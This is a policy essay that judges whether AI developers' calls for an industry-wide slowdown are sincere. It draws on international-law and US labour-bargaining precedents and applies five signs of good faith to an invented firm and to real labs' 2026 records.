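The International Court of Justice (1996) interpreted this promise strictly in an opinion for the UN General Assembly. The judges disagreed about whether using nuclear weapons could ever be lawful, but they agreed unanimously that countries must pursue in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" talks on disarmament. They said the duty under Article VI was to achieve a precise result. The opinion was only advisory, and thirty years later all five countries still have their weapons.

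A duty to achieve a slowdown would be unfair to a single developer, because its rivals can always refuse. But under the opinion, a country that is happy for the talks to go on forever isn't doing its duty, even if it attends every meeting.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, tried to enforce the duty in 2014 by suing the United Kingdom. It complained that Britain had started no disarmament negotiations, declined to cooperate with some diplomatic initiatives, and was replacing and modernising its weapons. The judges never decided whether this was bad faith. They split eight to eight in 2016, and the president's casting vote ended the case on the ground that there was no legal dispute between the two countries when it began.

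A dispute existed only if Britain knew, or could not have failed to know, that the Marshall Islands was accusing it of breaking its obligations. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), the majority found no statement clear enough. In 2013 the Marshall Islands' foreign minister had urged all nuclear states to "intensify efforts", but this was encouragement, not an accusation. In February 2014 the country did say that nuclear states were failing in their legal obligations, but at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, that Britain didn't attend, and without specifying what Britain had done wrong.

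Alvarez-Jimenez, in *The International Law Gaze*, accused the International Court of Justice of bowing to the nuclear powers. A dissenting judge wrote that the court had never before rejected a case outright because no dispute existed at the time of filing. Refusing to hear a case for that reason does seem harsh. But the majority's reading of the statements is still useful for judging developers, because rivals can't be said to have refused something that nobody clearly asked them to do.

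The International Court of Justice had given better guidance on how to negotiate in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969. West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands over how to divide the seabed. Its neighbours wanted equidistance lines, which, according to the court's summary, leave each country the areas nearest to its own coast. Germany's coast curves inwards between the other two, so the lines would have converged and left it with a small wedge.

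The judges held that Germany did not have to accept this method and that the countries had to negotiate. They added that negotiations are not meaningful when a party "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it". In 1971 the three countries agreed on boundaries that gave Germany a much larger share.

This standard suits developers better than a duty of result because a developer can meet it even if every rival refuses, provided it was willing to change its terms.

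### Thirty meetings at a hospital

American labour law deals with sham negotiations more often, because it requires employers and unions to bargain whether they want to or not. They must meet at reasonable times and "confer in good faith", but neither has to agree to anything or make a concession. *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (Carey, Michalski and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that the duty "presupposes a desire to reach ultimate agreement". An employer that wants a contract may bargain as hard as it likes, but meeting and talking with no intention of agreeing is surface bargaining, which is illegal.

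George Washington University Hospital and the union for about 150 of its service workers had settled each of their two previous contracts within a week. Their next negotiation ran to 30 sessions over almost two years without producing an agreement. Judge Childs (2025), in *District Hospital Partners, L.P. v. National Labor Relations Board*, describes three demands that the hospital pressed for 14 months. The first would have let it discipline workers without cause, use outside contractors without limit and change benefits at any time. The second would have barred strikes, and the third would have replaced binding arbitration with non-binding mediation, even for dismissals. The union accepted 22 of the 26 parts of the first demand, and the hospital responded by restoring nearly all its original wording.

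The National Labor Relations Board found that this was surface bargaining, and in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the finding as well supported. The workers would have had fewer rights under the hospital's contract than with no contract, so the board could infer that the hospital did not expect the union to sign. The hospital dropped its no-strike demand only after the union filed a legal charge, and it reserved the right to bring the demand back. Childs wrote that an employer can't erase bad faith with concessions that come only after legal intervention.

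In 2021 the same board had reached the opposite conclusion, finding lawful hard bargaining based on the long negotiations and the number of proposals exchanged. It later threw out that decision because a member of the majority had owned shares in a fund that invested in the hospital's parent company. Miller Canfield's *Hard Bargaining or Unlawful Bargaining* adds that both panels split two to one, the first with a Republican majority and the second with a Democratic one.

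The later decision is more persuasive, because people can meet 30 times without being sincere. But sincerity can be hard to detect. Carey and colleagues cite an earlier ruling that judges must be cautious about inferring bad faith from the terms of a proposal.

### Five signs

These cases suggest five signs that a developer's attempt is serious:

1. It proposes specific terms.
2. It approaches the parties whose consent it needs.
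3. It accepts some cost.
4. It does nothing that undermines its proposal.
5. It persists after a refusal.

**Specific terms** give a rival something to accept, whereas Britain could have agreed to "intensify efforts" without changing anything. But the hospital's demands were also specific, and they weren't a sign of good faith. A developer with a six-month lead could make a detailed proposal that everyone freeze their models at today's level for ten years, which would preserve its lead. One test is whether the company would sign the same terms if it were in second place. A vague proposal isn't always a bad sign, because a company may sensibly start with an outline to learn what its rivals need. It should supply the details once somebody shows interest.

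**Approaching the right parties** means asking rivals, or a government that can bind them, for an answer. A chief executive who argues for a slowdown only in interviews has not done this. A company can fake this sign by writing to a rival that is certain to refuse and then publicising the refusal. A real approach is also easy to miss if it is made in private. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Kennedy administration privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the public did not learn of the promise for years.

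AI companies have another reason to be discreet, because lawyers worried about antitrust may tell executives not to contact competitors, or not to talk about it if they have. In the Marshall Islands case, the court treated silence as revealing only when the situation called for a response. A rival's written offer calls for one, even if the company can say only that its lawyers are studying it, but a journalist's question may not.

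**Accepting a cost** makes an offer more believable, because a company that only wanted praise would avoid paying much for it. Suppose a developer delays a model and loses $300 million in sales, but the delay also brings in $350 million of business from banks that want a cautious supplier. The company is $50 million better off and might have delayed the model without caring about a slowdown. Outsiders can seldom calculate the net cost, so they should be careful about praising a sacrifice. Timing can help them judge, since a delay that begins the day before a Senate hearing deserves less credit than one that begins when the company is under little public scrutiny.

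A developer that offers to slow down if its rivals do gives up little until they accept, so the lack of a large sacrifice doesn't prove the offer is insincere. Smaller steps, such as letting inspectors in early or assigning senior staff to work out the terms, are better evidence of whether it is serious.

**Undermining conduct** is easiest to recognise when a company lobbies against a bill that contains its own proposal, though it can hide this by paying a campaign group to do the lobbying. Continued building is harder to interpret. The Marshall Islands argued that Britain's new weapons showed it wasn't trying to disarm, but a developer that has offered to stop if others do isn't contradicting itself by training models while it waits. It would contradict its offer if it sped up during the talks so that a freeze would leave it further ahead. Even then, an assessor should check the dates, because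 a data centre that opens during the talks may have been contracted two years earlier.

The publisher of the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* lacked **persistence**. After three years of talks with its journalists' union, it declared a deadlock in July 2020 and imposed its own terms, although the union had offered to meet and asked for dates a week earlier. Some of the imposed terms were better for the workers than the publisher's "last, best, and final offer", so it evidently could still make concessions. The Third Circuit's *PG Publishing Co., Inc. v. NLRB* (2025) upheld the National Labor Relations Board's finding that the publisher had bargained in bad faith and declared deadlock too early. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the publisher's appeal (The Pittsburgh Progress, *Supreme Court declines to hear Post-Gazette’s appeal of healthcare costs*, 2026). The union also had lapses: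 it had cancelled one meeting because of the pandemic and left a written response unanswered.

A company can fake persistence by repeating an offer that nobody could accept, so it's worth checking whether the terms change from one attempt to the next. But giving up may be reasonable. In its 2021 decision the labour board thought that a union facing extreme demands must still test the employer with counterproposals, according to Proskauer's *NLRB employer's hard bargaining proposals by themselves did not violate duty*. Childs was more sympathetic to the union and quoted an earlier ruling that nobody has to "continue the charade". When a rival refuses, a developer could reasonably take a middle course and ask what terms the rival would accept. If the rival won't name any, the developer can stop for the time being.

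### A company with a mixed record

Merrow is an invented AI developer. In March it publishes a six-page proposal under which the leading developers would train no model larger than their current ones for nine months, with the same evaluators at every company. The proposal has no provision for dealing with a company that cheats. Merrow asks the Justice Department whether the plan would be lawful. When reporters ask if it has spoken to its rivals, it replies that its lawyers have advised it not to comment.

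In April Merrow delays its next model by eight weeks. Several large customers praise its caution and sign new contracts. In May a trade association Merrow belongs to lobbies against a bill with a nine-month limit much like the one in Merrow's proposal. Merrow says the association didn't consult it, but doesn't criticise the association or leave. In June two rivals publicly reject Merrow's proposal. Merrow says nothing more about it until November, when it publishes a new version that includes penalties for cheating.

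Ines and Tom, two assessors with no stake in the company, study this record. They agree that the proposal was specific enough for a rival to answer, and that the delay proves little because Merrow may have profited from it.

Ines thinks the attempt was serious. She is impressed by the letter to the Justice Department, because a favourable reply would have removed Merrow's best excuse for going no further. She suspects that the silence after June was also on legal advice, and thinks the new penalties show that Merrow had listened to objections.

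Tom thinks Merrow wanted credit for the proposal more than it wanted the limit. It could have told its trade association to stop opposing the bill, or told Congress it supported the bill. Neither would have carried much antitrust risk, because the law protects lobbying. So legal advice may explain why Merrow didn't talk about its rivals, but not why it kept quiet about the bill.

Ines and Tom can disagree this much without either being careless. Suppose both start with odds of 3 to 1 (75%) that Merrow is serious, before considering the lobbying and the months of silence. Ines thinks an unserious company is 1.5 times as likely as a serious one to let its trade association lobby this way, and that both kinds of company are equally likely to stay silent. Her odds fall to 3 ÷ 1.5, or 2 to 1 (67%). Tom thinks an unserious company is three times as likely to allow the lobbying and twice as likely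 to stay silent. His odds fall to 3 ÷ 6, or 1 to 2 (33%).

Tom may be counting the same evidence twice. He treats the lobbying and the silence as independent, but both may have happened because one cautious lawyer told Merrow to stay out of public arguments about the limit. If he counted them as a single fact, three times as likely from an unserious company as from a serious one, his estimate would be 50%.

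Merrow could help settle the argument by letting an independent evaluator read its letters to its rivals and the trade association, if the evaluator agreed to keep the details confidential. If the letters showed that Merrow asked both rivals in July what they would accept, Tom should probably agree with Ines. Ines should give up her view if they showed that Merrow's policy chief approved the association's campaign. Merrow might have good reasons to withhold its lawyers' advice, but withholding everything would be harder to justify, since Merrow is the one asking to be excused.

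## What developers have said and done

Merrow's whole record covers less than a year. The real developers have been making promises about the race since 2018, and have dropped or rewritten several of them. This table applies the five signs to what each had done in public by early December 2026:

| Developer | Specific terms | Right parties | Cost accepted | Undermining conduct | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
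| Anthropic | Five principles for a law, no draft pact | Congress and its rivals | Training delay of at least six weeks | Weak draft bill; plans for self-improving AI | Since June |
| OpenAI | Shared limits without enforcement | White House and its rivals | Two pauses, a shelved model, no listing this year | Greg Brockman's campaign donations | Since July |
| Google DeepMind | A standards body, no limit on pace | Its rivals | None announced | Opposition to state safety bills | Since January, with few details |
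| SpaceXAI | None | Public endorsement only | None announced | None known | None |
| Meta | None | None | None announced | Open opposition to a slowdown | None |
| Leading Chinese developers | None | None | None announced | None known | None |

Nearly everything in the top two rows happened after May 2026. The dates matter as much as the entries, because a company that makes serious offers now may have had no excuse a year ago.

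### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. By AGI it meant AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. OpenAI was worried that a race in the last stage of AGI development would leave no time for safety. It wrote that a typical trigger for the promise might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

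OpenAI's promise does not require the rival to do anything in return. OpenAI could hardly use the race as an excuse for breaking it, because the promise applies only when the project in front is a careful one. If OpenAI stepped aside, it would lose the lead, but not to a worse developer.

The weakness is that only OpenAI could decide when the condition was met, because the charter provides for no other judge and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. In January 2026 Amodei said at Davos that AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, perhaps a little longer. If OpenAI believed Anthropic would build such AI in that time, the condition was close to being met. But OpenAI could have answered that it was just as close to building it, or that Anthropic was not value-aligned.

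OpenAI mentioned the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay it published a few months after releasing ChatGPT, and described it as part of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives. In April 2026 it published new principles that left the promise out (Euronews, 2026). Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that drives people to do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody had the ring. That is a reason not to help a rival become the sole winner, but it doesn't justify continuing to race against a careful rival. OpenAI could have replaced the old promise with an offer to slow down together.

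OpenAI can't use the race as an excuse for what it did before the summer of 2026, because until then it had barely looked for a way out. It released GPT-4 in March 2023 and its rivals took about a year to catch up, so it can't say that they were forcing its pace in 2023. If Amodei is right that models were then too weak for a slowdown to be useful, OpenAI did nothing that year that needed excusing. By early 2026 the competition was much closer, but OpenAI had still not publicly offered to slow down with anyone. It had also opposed California's safety bill and asked Washington to override state laws.

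In June OpenAI argued that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That is a good argument for asking the government to set a limit, but OpenAI did not clearly ask for one at the time. In July Altman went further, telling reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed "the need to pace it as the models get more capable" with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped word the employees' letter, Axios reported. He did not say what would make OpenAI itself slow down, or who would decide.

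OpenAI's actions then became more convincing than Altman's words. The company paused training twice, and Altman ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, telling Fortune that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The release was consistent with a policy of pacing, which meant waiting for adequate safety rather than stopping.

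From August, OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for not stopping alone for a year. It accepted some losses, talked to its rivals and, in November, proposed shared limits. This doesn't excuse everything it has left undone. Its November proposal lacks any means of enforcement, and Brockman's campaign donations still count against the company.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic made its strongest promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it would temporarily stop training if its AI grew faster than its "ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted by PC Gamer. GovAI explains that the policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

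This condition did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic would judge for itself whether the condition was met, but against requirements it had published in advance for the nearer levels. It left the higher levels largely undefined. The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures Anthropic wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

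- Tests often could not show whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but that did not prove they would help anyone make a weapon.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard of security as "currently not possible".

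A statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, was blunter and blamed "heightened competition" along with weak regulation.

Only competition and weak regulation are part of the race excuse. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous would normally be a reason for more caution, and Anthropic says it did apply the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. The point about impossible safeguards is odder, because a company whose models are improving faster than it can protect them is in exactly the position the 2023 promise was meant for. Anthropic might reply that it could then be paused for years while others carried on, but that is again an argument about competition.

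The company's own account also contains evidence that asking rivals to slow down would not have been futile. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of its own, and that its current safeguards came at a reasonable cost. Rivals had therefore already copied one cautious step without a law or treaty. They might not have copied an expensive pause, but this history gave Anthropic more reason to make them an offer than to assume they would refuse.

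The company replaced the old promise with two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed to contain the risk, for as long as it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that *every* competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

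Anthropic is most likely to face a situation between those two, a close race in which some rivals are careful and one is not. Amodei thinks the American companies are only months apart, so a clear lead would be rare. If four competitors had excellent safeguards and a fifth had none, Anthropic would be free to continue. Anthropic then resembles firm C in the earlier example, whose condition became so strict that its willing rivals could never satisfy it. Anthropic also decides whether either condition is met, and admits that it will often lack the information to know.

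In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and he asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" A promise that a company can rewrite when keeping it looks burdensome gives rivals little to rely on, though Anthropic had always described the policy as something it would revise, and it announced the change before reaching the levels that worried it most. In May 2025, the month it first put its security standard into effect, Anthropic had already narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level. Anthropic issued three further versions of the policy between February and the end of May 2026.

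On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Anthropic's June essay suggested that the company make such promises harder to abandon by selling investors the right to sue if it broke or changed its policy within five years. The reader's price of $100 billion is hardly practical, but a smaller contract of the same kind would let someone other than Anthropic enforce the promise.

### Two chief executives at Davos

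About a month before the revision, Amodei and Hassabis discussed slowing down at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, but "that would require some coordination," according to the forum's transcript. He expected AGI in five to ten years. Amodei thought it could come much sooner but said he would prefer Hassabis's dates. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, pointed out that Amodei could just slow down.

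Amodei replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. But if the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the race would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

That statement was in effect conditional on an end to chip sales, which the US government controlled. But if Amodei was confident of an agreement with Google DeepMind, he could have started negotiating right away, on terms that would take effect only if the government tightened its controls. A month after Davos, Anthropic was citing competition among developers as the reason it could no longer promise to pause. The customers who later sued the AI companies allege that a working group has been meeting since July, six months after Davos.

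Until February 2026, Anthropic hardly needed the excuse that its rivals forced it to race, because it had promised to stop its most dangerous work regardless of what they did. From February to May, the excuse fails. Anthropic withdrew the promise because of a threat that it said had not yet arisen, and it had made no public offer to the competitors its chief executive thought he could reach agreement with. In May it was also urging Washington to build up the American lead.

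Hassabis gave a clearer answer in another session. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that when asked whether he would support a pause if every company and every country joined in, he replied, "I think so." This commits him to very little because, like the nuclear test ban, the condition gives every participant a veto, including companies nobody has heard of yet.

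(At the end of the joint session, one of the two men said that a longer wait would be "better for the world". The Forum's transcript, which speech-recognition software produced, gives the line to Hassabis, and Transformer gives it to Amodei. Either could have said it, since both had already said much the same.)

### What Anthropic said in June

The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, made a new conditional promise on 4 June. If there were systems to check that developers everywhere had really slowed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

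That sentence contains three conditions: the checking systems must exist, the other developers must slow, and the company's expectation about itself must turn out to be right. Anthropic did not say how close to the frontier a developer had to be to count, how a pause would start and end, or who would rule on disputes. It promised to help build the missing systems and to talk with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies.

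Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American he didn't think the offer was "a genuine call to slow down" and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The timing encouraged this suspicion. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing a week earlier, and had recently overtaken OpenAI to become the most valuable AI company, at $965 billion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes the same coincidence. People in Shanghai were already reading the offer as part of a share sale, which matters because Anthropic's conditions require labs in more than one country to stop.

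Suspicious timing is weak evidence on its own. A large company nearly always has some deal in progress, and in the same month Amodei asked for binding tests of frontier models, which would restrict Anthropic too. The bigger problem is that Anthropic gave up nothing by making the June statement, and its rivals could learn little from it about what they would have to do. The statement improved Anthropic's excuse somewhat, since the company was at last saying publicly what might make it stop. But an assessor couldn't tell from that summer's evidence alone whether the company would keep its word.

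### Going faster while asking to go slower

Anthropic's actions in the autumn are the hardest part of any developer's record to judge. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised to let in outside evaluators. In October, the company filed publicly for its stock market listing. In November, it released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and went public, and at the end of that month it delayed training its next model.

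In an assessment published on 5 November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

Suppose the doubled rate continued. In the 79 days between Amodei's September essay and the training delay, Anthropic would have made as much progress as it used to make in 158 days. Stopping all work for six weeks would then give up 84 days' worth of progress at the old rate, a little over half of that. The real delay gives up less, because it affects only one stage of training and other research continues.

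METR's estimate makes it harder for Anthropic to present itself as merely keeping up with competitors. It doesn't prove bad faith, because it describes October, which was too soon to reflect a change of course made in September. METR also studied only one company, so its figure can't show whether Anthropic was following its competitors' pace or setting it.

In the February version of the policy that replaced its 2023 promise, Anthropic set one of its danger thresholds at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. On 10 November it told investors in an amended filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A policy like the 2023 one would have required a pause if Anthropic crossed such a threshold without adequate safeguards.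 The new policy requires Anthropic to publish its reasoning about the risk, and requires a delay only if one of the policy's conditions about competitors is met.

There is a more direct conflict between Anthropic's stock market filing and Amodei's earlier statement, in September, that recursive self-improvement must be "pursued very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. He also finds that, apart from admitting evaluators, the company does not intend to pace the frontier on its own.

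Both can be honest, because a company must tell investors how it expects to make money if nothing changes, and its chief executive can still want the rules to change. But "if at all" suggests that Amodei might give up the plan, and people who have just bought shares on the basis of it would have reason to object.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) argues that investors should test whether the power to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News (2026) also expects the pressure for profit to test the company's mission. According to Mowshowitz, however, the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special share. Shareholders who dislike a pause can sell, which would hurt the company, but they can't outvote the founders. So Anthropic cannot fairly say that its investors compel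 it to race.

Before the listing, the company had about $131 billion on hand and had brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. It could easily pay its safety researchers through a pause of several months. But it had also chosen to sign contracts committing it to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, which would make a pause of a year or two much more dangerous for the company.

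### A cynic and an admirer

People who distrust the companies attribute the events of the autumn to self-interest. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed out that an agreed slowdown could freeze the leading labs' advantage. Another investor, Gavin Baker, thought Amodei was surely sincere but that his proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run.

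On the night of 12 September, after the chief executives had endorsed a slower pace, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

Both companies did better by this test than Mowshowitz expected. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models eight days later, though in response to a security failure rather than to him. Anthropic took eleven weeks to begin its delay, which went further than the intentions he had found in the filing because the company acted alone and no incident had forced it to.

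Anthropic waited until it had the investors' money before announcing a delay. Announcing it in October would have been better evidence of sincerity. But a company that talked about safety only to sell shares would have had no reason to delay anything after selling them.

Olson reports that markets around the world dipped on the Monday after the September announcements, which is another difficulty for the idea that slowdown talk is advertising. The cynics also disagree about what Anthropic stood to gain. Karpf thought that the company was winning when Amodei called for a slowdown, and so wanted to protect its lead. Mowshowitz says it struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, which would give it a motive to slow a rival that was catching up. We can't learn much about the company's motives from an account that works equally well whether it is ahead or behind.

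Distrust of the evaluators is a stronger reason to doubt that the companies' offers would work than to doubt that the companies are sincere. Olson notes that critics list many financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR, and that competitors might therefore refuse to accept METR as a judge. Some safety organisations employ former staff of the companies or accept free use of their models. If "verifiably" means "to METR's satisfaction", a rival has some reason to hesitate, so a developer that wants agreement should let its competitors help choose the evaluators.

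An admirer of the companies would stress that they had little help. Four customers sued them within a week of the September exchange. Washington had called the idea of a slowdown a hoax, then produced an accord that Basu sums up as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Given this, a six-week delay and access for evaluators are more than competition alone would have produced.

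This is a good defence against the charge that the companies did nothing, but it doesn't cover everything they did. No court or president made Anthropic circulate a bill that would not have affected the race, choose 14 days for its waiting period instead of 60, or speed up its research with AI.

A comment on Anthropic's June essay sets out the argument the company would need for that speed. If a developer is more careful than its competitors, staying ahead lowers the risk but also makes everyone go faster. Racing is worthwhile only if the benefit of its care is greater than the harm from the extra speed. For example, if Anthropic's care lowers the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points and its effect on the pace adds 2, it should carry on. If its effect on the pace doubles to 4, it should not, even though it is as careful as before. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real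 ones, but a company that has doubled its speed needs to make this argument again rather than rely on the version it accepted in 2024.

Since September, Anthropic has had a good excuse for not taking a long pause alone, because it has named the kind of law it wants, given evaluators access, and accepted a modest but real delay. Its excuse for going as fast as it did that autumn is poor, because it had the money and control to go slower, and its later conduct showed that it could.

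### Google DeepMind and Elon Musk

Google DeepMind has said for as long as Anthropic has that it would like to slow down, but it has done less about it. Hassabis proposed a standards body in the summer and endorsed Amodei's essay in September, though he said the details needed to be worked out. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google agreed in May to let the government test its models. Google has not announced a pause or delay comparable to those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

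Google DeepMind also has the weakest claim of any developer that slowing down would ruin it. Google makes enormous profits from advertising and does not need a better model every few months to survive, though it worries about AI replacing its search engine. Hassabis can still argue that a more reckless company would overtake his. But his company opposed California's bill in 2024, and for most of 2026 his stated condition was that practically everyone in the world should stop, so the excuse of duress fails up to September. Since then, according to Lehane, Google DeepMind has been talking to OpenAI and Anthropic, and those talks may be serious. Until it says what terms it would accept, or slows some of its own work, it has not done enough to be excused.

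Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. This did not strictly contradict the letter, which covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, because a new company had none. Still, adding a competitor does not usually make a dangerous race safer. In 2024 he supported California's bill, which none of the three largest developers supported without reservations.

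Musk's three-word endorsement in September 2026 set no condition that anyone could meet. SpaceXAI signed the White House accord, and Axios reports that xAI had joined the government's testing scheme in May, but neither step limits how fast the company trains models. Musk could easily improve his position by saying which of Amodei's limits he would sign. Until he does, the race does not excuse his company's decision to enter it in 2023 or its conduct in 2026.

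### Meta and the Chinese developers

Meta has not really asked to be excused. Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown, so he isn't claiming that rivals force him to do something he thinks is wrong. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that at the signing of the accord he spoke of the companies' agreement on several layers of auditing and control, and of the need to give the public confidence that the technology works as intended. Meta released its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October, exactly a month after Amodei's essay. The company needs an excuse only if Zuckerberg is wrong to think a slowdown unnecessary, and in that case it can't use the race as its excuse, because it turned down the chance to leave it.

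Other developers can point to Meta as at least one rival that actually refused, but how much this helps them depends on how close Meta's models are to theirs. The independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its index of model intelligence, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. That score was not for the stronger Full version, which may be closer. On this evidence, Meta's refusal gives the leaders a reason not to stop for years, but not a reason to reject a pause of a few months.

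The leading Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, have made no comparable public offer, and Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of moment. They also have not used the race as an excuse. If they did, they could fairly argue that pausing alone would achieve little, since they are behind and the Americans would still be racing. But American developers give Chinese progress as their main reason for not slowing further, so an offer from a Chinese developer could matter more than another essay from an American one.

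American developers shouldn't treat this silence as a refusal. Amodei's September plan asks companies in democratic countries to agree on limits and leaves the rest to governments. No American developer has publicly proposed terms to Alibaba or DeepSeek. Yet Fortune reported that Anthropic's own condition for a pause includes labs in several countries, so someone will have to tell the Chinese labs what they would have to do.
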